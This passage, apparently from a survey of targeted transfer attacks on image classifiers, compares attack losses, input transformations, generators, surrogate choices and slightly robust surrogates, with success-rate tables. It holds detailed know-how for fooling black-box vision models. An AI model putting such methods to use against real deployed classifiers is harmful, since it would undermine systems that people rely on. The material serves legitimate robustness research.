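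| Po+Trip | 27.9 / 51.2 / 54.8% | 17.9 / 35.5 / 34.7% |
| Logit | 31.4 / 64.0 / 71.8% | 23.8 / 55.0 / 62.4% |
| Cross-entropy, $T = 5$ | 33.3 / 69.9 / 77.8% | 24.8 / 59.9 / 66.1% |

On DenseNet-121, the logit loss leads cross-entropy by 4.4 points after 20 rounds and by 29 points after 300. These figures are close to those of Zhao and colleagues, but the two studies share code, so this is not a fully independent confirmation.

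Stopping an attack early can reverse the ranking of methods. When Zhao and colleagues attacked several surrogates at once, Po+Trip had a higher success rate than cross-entropy after 20 rounds (56.8% against 51.6%) but a lower one after 100 (84.4% against 87.7%). They see no reason to limit an attacker to so few rounds, since 100 took about one second per image on a single graphics processor. Even 100 rounds are too few for the logit loss, which gained another eight percentage points by round 300. Qin and colleagues found a further gain of only 1.5 points between rounds 300 and 400.

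The advantage of the logit loss depends on the target class. Zhao and colleagues chose targets by their rank on the unaltered image. Between the second-ranked class and the last, success fell from 83.8% to 52.8% with the logit loss and from 89.9% to 25.1% with cross-entropy. When Weng and colleagues repeated this, success with cross-entropy also fell steeply, from 77.4% to 7.0%, but cross-entropy no longer beat the logit loss on the easiest targets.

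The choice of loss also matters less when the input varies more. With MI-TI-DI alone, Qin and colleagues measured 45.5% success on DenseNet-121 for cross-entropy and 74.9% for the logit loss. Adding Admix raised these to 90.2% and 91.4%. This is likely because $p_t$ stays further from one when the surrogate classifies a heavily altered copy. The effect was weaker on VGG-16, where the logit loss still led by 18 points with Admix.

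### Flat regions and local patterns

Most attacks that build on MI-TI-DI make the surrogate's task harder, so that the perturbation can't depend on details that other networks lack.

Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), proposed by Qin and colleagues, aims to move the image into a flat region, where the loss stays low all around it. In each round, the attack first searches near the current image for a second, opposing perturbation, the one that most increases the attack's loss. It then computes the gradient at that worst point and uses it to update the image. If the victim's loss is a slightly shifted version of the surrogate's, an image in a flat region is more likely to keep a low loss on the victim than one in a narrow dip.

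Success builds slowly this way, so a "late start" version runs the ordinary attack for 100 rounds before adding the opposing perturbation. Adding this version to MI-TI-DI with the logit loss raised success from 74.9% to 88.5% on DenseNet-121 and from 10.9% to 33.2% on Inception-v3, but it took about 2,800 gradient calculations per image, compared with 400. The extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because success rose only to 76.9% and 11.2% when Qin and colleagues instead used ten random resizings per round.

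The self-universality attack (SU) of Wei and colleagues follows from their finding about perturbations that work on many images. An attacker may have no other images, so SU uses pieces of the one at hand. A round goes like this:

1. Crop a random piece that covers a tenth of the image, and enlarge it to full size.
2. Add the same perturbation to the whole image and to the enlarged piece.
3. Compute the loss for the target class on both.
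4. Compare the surrogate's internal features for the two, and subtract a small multiple of their cosine similarity from the loss.
5. Update the perturbation with the MI-TI-DI rule.

The perturbation must therefore produce the target class through similar features on two quite different backgrounds. With cross-entropy, the crops alone raised average success across four surrogates from 9.8% to 10.9%, and adding the feature comparison raised it to 15.6%. Crops from the centre and the corners worked about equally well, but replacing the crops with random noise nearly ruined the attack.

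Results with SU also show that a harder task needs more rounds. With cross-entropy, targeted transfer to DenseNet-121 succeeded for only 6.2% of images after 20 rounds with SU, compared with 27.1% without it. After 300 rounds, the rates were 54.2% with SU and 44.3% without it. SU adds less with the logit loss, raising success from 71.8% to 75.5% after 300 rounds. A similar need for more rounds may explain why random rotations and rescalings reduced Sangxia Huang's targeted success in the 2017 competition.

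### Many small targets

The Everywhere attack, which Zeng and colleagues presented at a 2025 conference, tries to put the target class in every part of an image, because networks can rely on different parts to recognize it. They showed this difference with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that contribute most to a class's score, on an image they had attacked on VGG-16 with "marmoset" as the target. VGG-16 detected a marmoset in the lower part of a flower crown, but ResNet-50 relied on the lower right of the image and didn't detect one there.

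In each round, the attack applies DI, divides the image into a grid of 16 blocks and picks nine at random. For each of the nine, it copies the image and fills everything outside the block with a uniform neutral colour. It then computes the target-class loss on the whole image and the nine copies together. Over 200 rounds, each block has to acquire enough features of the target class to be recognisable alone.

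To check the explanation, Zeng and colleagues measured the share of the victim's highlighted area that the surrogate's also covered. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and cross-entropy loss, the share rose from 38% to 65% for ResNet-50 and from 25% to 50% for Inception-v3. However, a surrogate that highlighted the whole image would score 100% whatever area the victim highlighted. The increase therefore confirms that the attack spreads the target over more of the image, but is weaker evidence that this causes the transfer.

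The paper's main comparison tests six attacks under the same conditions, each with and without the Everywhere scheme. "Margin" is a variant of the temperature method that sets the divisor automatically. Clean feature mixup (CFM) mixes features from other images into the surrogate's internal layers, so the attack has to reach the target class despite competing content. Each figure is an average over four victims other than the surrogate, three of them convolutional and one a transformer (Swin).

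| Attack | ResNet-50 surrogate: alone | ResNet-50 surrogate: with Everywhere | VGG-16 surrogate: alone | VGG-16 surrogate: with Everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 21.1% | 36.8% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Logit | 38.6% | 49.7% | 7.7% | 15.2% |
| Margin | 39.9% | 51.3% | 6.8% | 13.4% |
| SH | 40.9% | 54.0% | 8.2% | 14.2% |
| SU | 42.2% | 50.7% | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| CFM | 60.9% | 69.8% | 17.7% | 26.1% |

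Everywhere improves every attack, and CFM is clearly the strongest of the six. The four attacks between CFM and the weakest are too close to rank with confidence, since a success rate measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of up to 1.6 points. The abstract's figures for how much Everywhere improves the logit attack, 28.8% to 300%, are relative gains. The 300% is a rise in success rate from 2.1% to 8.4%, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

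Only CFM has the advantage of access to additional images. Everywhere processes ten images per round, whereas the plain attack processes one. Qin and colleagues' experiment with ten resizings suggests that this extra computation accounts for only a small part of Everywhere's gain.

### How far the best combinations reach

The studies share a baseline, MI-TI-DI with the logit loss, so their strongest results can be compared. Each cell in this table lists the figures for DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3, in that order.

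| Study | Rounds | Baseline | Combination | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 400 | 74.9 / 62.8 / 10.9% | MI-TI-DI, Admix and late-start RAP | 93.6 / 86.3 / 64.1% |
| Wei and colleagues | 300 | 71.8 / 62.8 / 9.6% | ODI, MI, TI and SU | 92.8 / 91.7 / 72.0% |
| Weng and colleagues | 300 | 71.8 / 62.4 / 10.9% | ODI, MI, TI and Margin | 93.3 / 83.7 / 69.4% |
| Zeng and colleagues | 200 | 70.0 / 61.9 / 9.1% | CFM and Everywhere | 87.7 / 81.9 / 55.3% |

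Object-based diverse input (ODI) is a stronger variant of DI that renders the image onto the surface of a three-dimensional object, such as a pillow or a book, before passing it to the surrogate.

The baselines agree to within five points on DenseNet-121 and within two on the other victims, so the set-ups are close enough for a rough comparison. The largest improvement is on Inception-v3, where the baseline succeeds on about one image in ten and the combinations on more than half. The 2025 result is not the highest, but Zeng and colleagues ran fewer rounds and didn't combine Everywhere with ODI or RAP, so the table does not show that Everywhere is weaker. Still, the table gives no sign that targeted transfer between these convolutional networks has improved much since 2022. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues reports 80.5% on VGG-16, which is in the same range.

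High rates on these three victims don't guarantee high rates elsewhere. SU averages 42.2% over the four victim models tested by Zeng and colleagues, but presumably the same attack reached only 3.4% on models other than the surrogate in the broader benchmark by Wang and colleagues.

### Generators trained for one class

All these attacks start afresh for each image. An alternative is to train a generator, a second network that turns any photograph into an attacked version in a single pass. The best-known example is TTP (transferable targeted perturbation). Its generator learns to alter photographs so that the surrogate's outputs for them resemble its outputs for real images of the target class. The training loss compares the two sets of outputs as a whole and also compares the similarities between neighbouring examples.

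TTP needs a separate generator for every combination of surrogate and target class. Zeng and colleagues note that their main comparison, with four surrogates and up to 1,000 target classes, would have required 4,000 generators. Studies therefore usually test TTP on ten target classes for which its developers have released generators. Those ten seem to be easier than average. Zhao and colleagues' logit attack had a success rate of 72.5% on VGG-16 with the ten classes, compared with 62.7% with the targets supplied for the 1,000 images.

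With those ten classes and ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, TTP reached 79.6% on DenseNet-121 and 78.6% on VGG-16, compared with 75.9% and 72.5% for the logit attack. In tests with four surrogates at once, Zhao and colleagues report that the logit attack did slightly better on average. Newer iterative attacks have also beaten TTP with a single surrogate. Qin and colleagues reached 95.7% and 88.1% with a RAP combination. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, CFM with Everywhere averaged 75.5% over four victims, compared with 59.8% for TTP. None of the other five attacks they tested beat TTP, even with Everywhere added.

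The comparison may understate what generators can do, because their training loss can also stall. Weng and colleagues replaced TTP's matching loss with ordinary cross-entropy and trained new generators on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Average success over four victim models, excluding the surrogate, fell from 79.7% to 76.0%. When they also divided the logits by 5, it rose to 90.2%. This version needs no images of the target class, and generators trained on paintings instead of photographs reached 87.4%.

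A single generator can also cover several classes if it receives the target class as an extra input. Zeng and colleagues trained such a generator, C-GSP, on the same ten classes. It averaged 47.3%, about 12 points below the separate TTP generators, and they expect its limited capacity to matter more as the number of classes grows. Generators therefore suit an attacker who wants to give many images the same few labels, since each new image then needs one pass through a network instead of several hundred rounds.

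## How much does success depend on the pair of architectures?

Many papers and benchmarks use ResNet-50 as their main surrogate, and it is an unusually good one. The same attack can fail almost every time with a different surrogate, even with the same budget and number of rounds.

### Twelve pairs under one attack

Weng and colleagues used four convolutional networks in turn as the surrogate and tested each one's adversarial images on the other three. The table gives top-1 targeted success for the logit loss with MI-TI-DI after 300 rounds at a budget of 16/255. Rows are surrogates and columns are victims.

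| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 71.8% | 62.4% | 10.9% | 48.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 43.5% | – | 37.8% | 7.5% | 29.6% |
| VGG-16 | 11.6% | 13.9% | – | 1.3% | 8.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 2.8% | – | 2.6% |

The attack is identical in all twelve cells, yet the highest rate is 55 times the lowest. Swapping surrogate and victim changes the result for every pair. As in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, transfer from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 (62.4%) is far higher than in the opposite direction (11.6%). The gap was also present after 20 rounds, when the rates were 23.8% and 3.4%, so it does not come from stopping at a particular round. The gap is smaller between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, where the rates are 71.8% one way and 43.5% the other.

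The best attack also depends on the surrogate. One of the losses that Weng and colleagues tested uses the angle between two vectors, the features $h(x)$ that enter the surrogate's last layer and that layer's weights $w_t$ for the target class:

$$J_{\text{angle}}(x,t) = -\frac{w_t\cdot h(x)}{\lVert w_t\rVert\,\lVert h(x)\rVert}$$

For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, combining this with cross-entropy at a temperature of 5 raised the success rate to 82.4%, about ten points higher than with the logit loss. From VGG-16 to ResNet-50, the same combination succeeded 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the logit loss. Weng and colleagues have no explanation for the failure on VGG-16.

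Such failures are easy to miss in averages. Over all twelve pairs, the combined loss averages 25.7% and the logit loss 22.4%, even though the combined loss almost never works from VGG-16. Similarly, the 48.4% average in the first row of the table is not representative of any of the three victims. The success rate is 10.9% against Inception-v3 and averages 67.1% against the other two.

### Transformers and newer convolutional networks

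The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes four networks that use self-attention, the mechanism transformers use to relate distant parts of an image. ViT is the original vision transformer. PiT and Swin reduce the resolution in stages, as convolutional networks do, and Visformer uses convolutions in its early layers.

The benchmark tests targeted and untargeted versions of some attacks. L2T chooses a combination of image transformations in each round, BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, and DeCoWA warps the image elastically. All the adversarial images in this table were generated using ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

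| Attack | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T, targeted | 80.5% | 88.6% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 75.3% | 93.6% | 84.3% |
| L2T, untargeted | 95.1% | 94.2% | 90.7% | 63.2% | 80.6% | 88.0% | 86.4% |
| BSR, targeted | 27.2% | 25.9% | 15.1% | 4.4% | 31.1% | 55.8% | 29.2% |
| BSR, untargeted | 96.8% | 95.6% | 90.8% | 54.3% | 79.9% | 89.3% | 84.7% |
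| DeCoWA, targeted | 20.7% | 21.7% | 15.3% | 7.2% | 26.7% | 58.3% | 31.5% |
| DeCoWA, untargeted | 98.7% | 97.7% | 94.2% | 59.8% | 63.9% | 82.6% | 75.6% |

In the untargeted rows, all three convolutional victims are easier to fool than any of the transformers. In the targeted rows, Visformer has the highest rate for all three attacks, and Swin has a higher rate than VGG-16 each time. Untargeted results are therefore a poor guide to which victims resist targeted attacks. Some of the difference may arise because the targeted attacks run for 300 rounds and the untargeted ones for 10. That would also explain why L2T has a higher targeted than untargeted rate on Visformer, which would be impossible if both rates came from the same images.

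The pattern extends to the 16 attacks for which Wang and colleagues report targeted results, all of which change the input or the loss. Of the seven victims, Visformer has the highest rate for 14 of the attacks, and ViT has the lowest for all 16. With CFM, for example, the rates are 63.7% on Visformer and 21.6% on ViT. "Transformer" is therefore too broad a category for predicting targeted success, and an average over the four transformers would hide how rarely most attacks work on ViT. These rates are for a normally trained surrogate, and one adversarially trained with a small radius may do better.

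The benchmark has no targeted results for the reverse direction, from a single transformer to convolutional networks. Its attacks on a ViT surrogate are all untargeted. It also has no results for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network whose design borrows from transformers.

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), another large benchmark of attacks, does include ConvNeXt. It has a matrix of 144 pairs made from three networks in each of four families (ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin), but only for untargeted attacks with a budget of about 8/255. For targeted attacks, it reports only an average over 17 victims, three of them adversarially trained, so an attack could fail on every ConvNeXt in that group without the average showing it.

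### Similarity works both ways

Swapping the surrogate and victim roles of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 changes targeted success by a factor of five. Similarity between networks is often used to explain such differences, but it cannot alone explain this one because it is the same in both directions. So is the cosine between the two networks' gradients at a given image. Part of the explanation must therefore lie in what makes an individual network a good surrogate or an easy victim.

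Skip connections, which pass a layer's input directly to later layers, are one possible explanation for why some surrogates work better than others. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, the two best surrogates in the matrix, both have them, while VGG-16 and Inception-v3 don't. But the four networks differ in many other ways.

*Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compares a targeted momentum attack with and without the skip gradient method, which gives more weight to gradients that flow through skip connections. Each success rate covers 75,000 attacks, with five random target classes for each of 15,000 images that both networks classify correctly. The attacks ran for only ten iterations, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

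| Surrogate | Victim | Momentum attack | With skip gradient method | Multi-layer feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 3.0% | 4.5% | 57.9% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 1.5% | 2.4% | 43.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 51.6% |
| ResNet-50 | MobileNet-v2 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 22.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 2.3% | 4.7% | 50.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 48.0% |
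| DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-201 | 5.5% | 10.0% | 77.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | MobileNet-v2 | 1.0% | 3.2% | 24.4% |

The skip gradient method helped for all eight pairs, but by at most 4.5 points. This shows that an attack can make better use of the skip connections a surrogate already has. Testing whether having skip connections makes a network a better surrogate would require training otherwise identical networks with and without them, which neither Inkawhich and colleagues nor the two benchmarks did.

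The last column is for their own method, which aims to make the image resemble the target class at several depths of the surrogate. For each of $N$ chosen layers, they train a small classifier that estimates from the layer's output $f_\ell(x)$ the probability $q_\ell$ that the image belongs to the target class. The attack then maximises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell}\left[q_\ell(x+\delta)+\eta\,\frac{\lVert f_\ell(x+\delta)-f_\ell(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert f_\ell(x)\rVert_2}\right]-\gamma\,J(x+\delta,t)$$

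The second term in the brackets rewards moving the features away from those of the original image, and $J$ is the cross-entropy loss. With this attack, DenseNet-121 is a slightly better surrogate than ResNet-50 against VGG-16, at 48.0% compared with 43.5%. ResNet-50 was far ahead in the matrix by Weng and colleagues, at 62.4% compared with 37.8%, so the ranking of surrogates also depends on the attack.

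### Networks of the same family

A shared architecture family seems to help transfer from DenseNet-121 but not from ResNet-50. The feature attack from DenseNet-121 reaches the target class 77.1% of the time on the larger DenseNet-201, far more often than on any other victim. The same attack from ResNet-50 does better on DenseNet-121 than on ResNet-152.

Inkawhich and colleagues chose which layers of ResNet-50 to attack by testing on DenseNet-121, which may have raised the success rate on that model. The plain momentum attack doesn't require choosing layers, and its success rates on ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 are almost equal. When DenseNet-121 was the surrogate, they chose the layers by testing on ResNet-50, so that choice can't explain why DenseNet-201 was the easiest victim.

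These comparisons hold the attack and the surrogate fixed, but the victims differ in depth and accuracy as well as in family. Zheng and colleagues compared more families, though only with untargeted attacks. They found substantial transfer within every family, but transfer between families did not track how similar their basic designs were. For example, transfer was high between ConvNeXt and Swin, although one uses convolutions and the other self-attention. They assumed that all the networks had the same training data and objectives, to isolate the effect of architecture.

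They propose comparing perturbations instead of architectures, using adversarial divergence, the distance between the distributions of perturbations that two networks produce for the same images. Pairs with lower divergence had higher untargeted transfer. Divergence describes the pairs better than family names do, but it does not identify which feature of a network leads to one kind of perturbation rather than another. An attacker also needs some access to the victim to calculate it.

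### Input size and accuracy

Inception-v3 normally takes 299 by 299 pixel images, while the other three networks in the matrix normally take 224 by 224. Resizing may destroy a perturbation that depends on fine detail, which could help explain the low rates on Inception-v3.

A result from Weng and colleagues fits this idea. Using the logit loss and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, they replaced random resizing and padding with ODI, the three-dimensional rendering method. Success rose from 10.9% to 67.4% on Inception-v3, but only from 62.4% to 76.8% on VGG-16. Inception-v3 is therefore not inherently resistant to targeted images from ResNet-50. But ODI changes the viewpoint, lighting and background as well as the size, so the result doesn't show that input size is the cause.

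In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, every image is 224 by 224 pixels, and the logit attack does almost as well on Inception-v3 (19.4%) as on VGG-16 (22.8%). This also fits the idea, but their version of the attack differs in other ways and reaches the target class only 57.2% of the time even on ResNet-50 itself. Because of these differences, the benchmark's columns can't simply be added to the matrix.

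Zheng and colleagues varied the image size from 32 to 400 pixels a side and found that attacks were less effective on small images. Their attacks were untargeted, and they did not isolate the effect of a mismatch between the surrogate's input size and the victim's. A controlled test for targeted attacks would keep both networks fixed and change only the resizing between them.

The victim's accuracy explains little of the variation in success. Zheng and colleagues list similar clean ImageNet accuracies for ResNet-50 (76.2%) and Inception-v3 (77.3%), but the logit attack from DenseNet-121 succeeds on 43.5% of images against ResNet-50 and 7.5% against Inception-v3. Less accurate networks are not always easier victims, either. MobileNet-v2 has an accuracy of 71.9%, compared with 78.3% for ResNet-152, but the feature attack from ResNet-50 succeeded less than half as often on MobileNet-v2 as on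 ResNet-152. In the Wang benchmark, however, MobileNet-v2 is one of the easier victims. None of these studies varied accuracy while keeping the architecture the same.

### When the training data differ

In nearly all tests of transfer between ImageNet classifiers, the surrogate and the victim are trained on the same images and labels. An attacker may not have the victim's training data, so Inkawhich and colleagues measured how much sharing that data matters.

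A and B are two small datasets built from ImageNet. Each has 15 broad classes, ten of which appear in both, but they share no photographs. Even the shared classes cover different things. For example, "bird" includes jays and magpies in A, and robins and chickadees in B. The surrogate was always a ResNet-50 and the victim a DenseNet-121, so only the training data changed.

| Victim's data | Surrogate's data | Momentum attack | Multi-layer feature attack |
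|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 19.2% | 77.8% |
| A | B | 11.4% | 56.2% |
| B | B | 21.4% | 78.5% |
| B | A | 11.7% | 63.1% |

Using different training data lowered the feature attack's success rate by 15 to 22 percentage points, or about a fifth to a quarter of its original value. The momentum attack's rate, which started much lower, fell by over 40% of its original value. The comparison isolates the effect of training data as a whole, but it can't separate the effect of new photographs from that of the five classes that differ.

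The absolute rates cannot be compared with those for 1,000 classes, because with 15 classes a victim model that spread its errors evenly would predict the target class in one of every 14 errors.

Inkawhich and colleagues also tried surrogates and victims with different numbers of classes. With a surrogate trained on all of ImageNet, the feature attack reached the target on the 15-class victims about 37% of the time. Dropping the cross-entropy term raised this to 45.5%, perhaps because the surrogate's boundaries between 1,000 classes don't match the victim's. With a 15-class surrogate and a victim trained on all of ImageNet, success was only about 12%. A 20-class surrogate doubled that to 24%, so the range of classes a surrogate has learned seems to matter a good deal.

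### When the target label does not exist on the surrogate

If the surrogate has no "snake" class, the attacker can't compute a loss for "snake". Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, get around this by attacking toward a related class that the surrogate does have:

1. Send ordinary images from each of the surrogate's classes to the victim and record its answers.
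2. Find a surrogate class that the victim often labels as the desired target. Many lizard images, for example, may come back as "snake".
3. Use that class as a proxy, and compute an image on the surrogate that resembles a lizard.
4. Submit the image to the victim and count a success if it answers "snake".

The method needs some queries to the victim, but only with unaltered images and before the attack begins.

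They tested it on new 15-class subsets of ImageNet with no labels or photographs in common. They attacked a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 together as surrogates. The rates below are averages over six victims, for a version of the feature attack without cross-entropy.

| Desired class on the victim | Proxy class on the surrogate | Any wrong class | Desired class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 75.8% | 65.3% |
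| Snake | Lizard | 69.8% | 56.5% |
| Big cat | House cat | 74.1% | 54.1% |
| Beetle | Insect | 68.0% | 32.0% |
| Crab | Turtle | 62.3% | 25.1% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 59.9% | 2.1% |

Targeted transfer is possible without shared labels, but it depends heavily on the proxy. The victims often classified images made to resemble small vehicles as "large vehicle". Images made to resemble boats fooled the victims almost as often, but the victims hardly ever classified them as "large vehicle", even though they had often given ordinary boat images that label. The link in step 2 therefore does not guarantee success.

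The victim's architecture matters here too. With turtle as the proxy for crab, success averaged 25.1%, but it was 10.8% on ResNet-34 and 49.1% on VGG-19.

In a second split, Inkawhich and colleagues gave the surrogate all the dog classes and the victim all the cat and vehicle classes, so that closely related classes were harder to find. The best result was 44.8%, for large vehicles with train as the proxy.

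They also used a group of ImageNet surrogates to attack networks trained on Places365, a dataset of 365 scene types. Of the 20 class pairs they selected as promising, eight had essentially the same label in both datasets and averaged 44%. The other twelve had only a related label and averaged 26%. The ranges overlap widely, though. "Barn" exists in both datasets and reached 20.9%, while "campsite", with "mountain tent" as its proxy, reached 59.5%.

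## Does a slightly robust surrogate produce better targeted transfer?

Adversarial training is a defence, but an attacker can also apply it to the surrogate. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found that a ResNet-50 trained to resist very small perturbations is a much better surrogate for targeted attacks than a standard one. With VGG-16 as the target, the slightly robust surrogate raised top-1 targeted success from 40.0% to 78.8%. A ResNet-50 trained to resist larger perturbations did worse than the slightly robust one.

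### Ten versions of ResNet-50

The surrogates were ten ResNet-50 networks that differed in their training radius. For a radius $\rho$, adversarial training looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\rho} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss, and the inner maximum ranges over perturbations with an L2 length of at most $\rho$, the radius. This limits the total length of the perturbation rather than the change to each value. The ten radii were 0 (standard training), 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

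At these radii, a "slightly robust" network resists changes far smaller than those the attacker makes. A perturbation that changes all 150,528 colour values by the full budget of 16/255 has an L2 length of about 24. A perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about 0.07 on the scale from 0 to 255, and one of length 1 changes each by about 0.66.

Springer and colleagues drew 1,000 validation images, one from each class, and randomly assigned target classes so that each class was used once and never for an image of its own class. If a victim gave every attacked image the same label, the targeted success rate would therefore be only 0.1%. They ran MI-TI-DI with the logit loss for 300 rounds at a budget of 16/255. They did not exclude images that a victim already classified as the target, but they plotted the clean baseline next to the results.

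The table gives top-1 targeted success for three of the radii. CLIP, the last victim, was trained to match images with short text descriptions. It classifies an image by finding the class name whose encoding is most similar to the image's.

| Victim | Radius 0 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
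| Inception-v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 22.9% | 52.5% | 47.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| NASNetLarge | 60.3% | 81.6% | 58.3% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| ViT (transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Targeted attacks transfer better to every victim from the surrogate trained at radius 0.1 than from the standard one. The gain is smallest on DenseNet-121, where the standard surrogate already did well, and largest on ResNet-50V2, a revised version of the surrogate's own architecture. The attack barely worked on CLIP until the surrogate was slightly robust; the standard surrogate gave four successes in 1,000.

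Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons with other studies. The standard surrogate reaches 43.6% on Inception-v3 here, whereas similar attacks from ResNet-50 reached about 10% in the studies by Zhao, Weng and others. Springer and colleagues used different images and a random resizing step that also flips the image, and any of these differences could affect the success rate.

### The best radius depends on the victim and the loss

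With the logit loss, success peaked at a radius of about 0.1 for all the convolutional victims and kept falling beyond 1. For transformers, it peaked at roughly 0.5 to 1. Springer and colleagues point out that an attacker who does not know the victim's architecture would have to compromise. The choice matters little on ViT, where the difference between 33.4% and 36.0% is within sampling error, but on CLIP, radius 1 more than doubles the success rate.

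They repeated the attack with cross-entropy and with Po+Trip. Their results, averaged over the eight convolutional victims, show that the position of the peak also depends on the loss. Each cell lists the rates for radii 0, 0.1 and 1.

| Loss | Eight convolutional victims | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.8 / 53.5 / 61.2% | 0.8 / 8.6 / 29.9% | 0.1 / 2.4 / 19.9% |
| Po+Trip | 23.2 / 57.7 / 51.7% | 1.3 / 11.4 / 22.0% | 0.3 / 3.3 / 12.4% |
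| Logit | 43.2 / 72.6 / 57.4% | 3.9 / 33.4 / 36.0% | 0.4 / 11.2 / 26.7% |

With cross-entropy, six of the eight convolutional victims are easier to attack from the radius-1 surrogate than from the radius-0.1 surrogate. At radius 1, cross-entropy also beats the logit loss on seven of the eight. A likely reason, which Springer and colleagues did not test, is that a more robust surrogate is harder to push to near certainty about the target class, so cross-entropy stalls later.

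On these victims, the surrogate's training mattered more than the attack's loss. Replacing cross-entropy with the logit loss on a standard surrogate added about 30 points, while keeping cross-entropy and switching to a slightly robust surrogate (radius 0.1) added about 41.

### Why too much robustness hurts

Springer and colleagues explain the rise and fall in terms of features. They define a feature as any function that maps an image to a number showing how strongly some pattern is present, and call it non-robust if a small perturbation can easily change that number. During adversarial training, features that a perturbation within the training radius can flip predict the class less reliably, so the network learns to depend on them less. A larger radius affects more features.

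A standard victim uses many non-robust features. Springer and colleagues hypothesise that a surrogate with a large training radius uses far fewer of them, so an attack optimised on that surrogate tends to leave the rest unchanged and has less effect on the victim's output. A small radius removes fewer features. If the removed features are mostly specific to the surrogate, the attack has to change features that other networks also use.

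This could also explain the later peak for transformers, although Springer and colleagues don't make the argument explicitly. A standard ResNet-50 probably shares some fine-grained features with other convolutional networks. Discarding them weakens the attack on those networks, and this loss soon outweighs the benefit of more robustness. If transformers use few of those features, discarding them weakens the attack less, so transfer keeps improving up to a higher level of robustness.

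### Matching one image's features

To test whether slightly robust surrogates really share more features with other networks, Springer and colleagues replaced the target class with a target image. The attack now tries to reproduce the activations of the surrogate's penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. The test has four steps:

1. Take a target image $x$ and a starting image $y_0$ from different classes.
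2. Compute the penultimate-layer features $F(x)$ of the target image on the surrogate.
3. Perturb the starting image, within the usual 16/255, so that its features on the surrogate come as close as possible to $F(x)$.
4. Run the target image and the perturbed image through the victim, and take the cosine between their features in the victim's own penultimate layer.

Step 3 solves

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 16/255}\;\lVert F(x)-F(y_0+\delta)\rVert_2$$

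The attack doesn't use class labels. If the surrogate and victim respond to the same patterns, an image that produces a response similar to the target's in the surrogate should do so in the victim too. Ten target images and 990 starting images gave 9,900 pairs for each surrogate. The attack used momentum and random resizing but not gradient smoothing, which had made these images transfer less well.

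Average cosines for eight of the twelve victims were as follows, with the last three being transformers.

| Victim | Radius 0 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| ResNet-50V2 | 0.284 | 0.497 | 0.510 | 0.484 | 0.321 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.706 | 0.679 | 0.584 |
| NASNetLarge | 0.356 | 0.541 | 0.482 | 0.437 | 0.271 |
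| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.226 | 0.202 | 0.074 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CCT | 0.048 | 0.202 | 0.248 | 0.241 | 0.093 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

Seven of the eight convolutional victims peak at radius 0.1, where the targeted attack also works best on them. The four transformers peak between 0.25 and 1. At radius 5, six convolutional victims are below their value for the standard surrogate, while all four transformers are still above theirs. This would be expected if a highly robust ResNet-50 lacks features that a standard one shares with other convolutional networks but not with transformers.

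Springer and colleagues also use the test to choose between two explanations of how a target class transfers. The surrogate and victim might share many features, or only a few especially vulnerable ones, just enough to change the label. With the standard surrogate, the cosines are low on most victims, including some, such as NASNetLarge, where the class attack succeeds more than half the time. This suggests that the standard surrogate's class attack works through a few features. Attacks from the slightly robust surrogates transfer much more of the target image's representation.

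### How far the test supports the explanation

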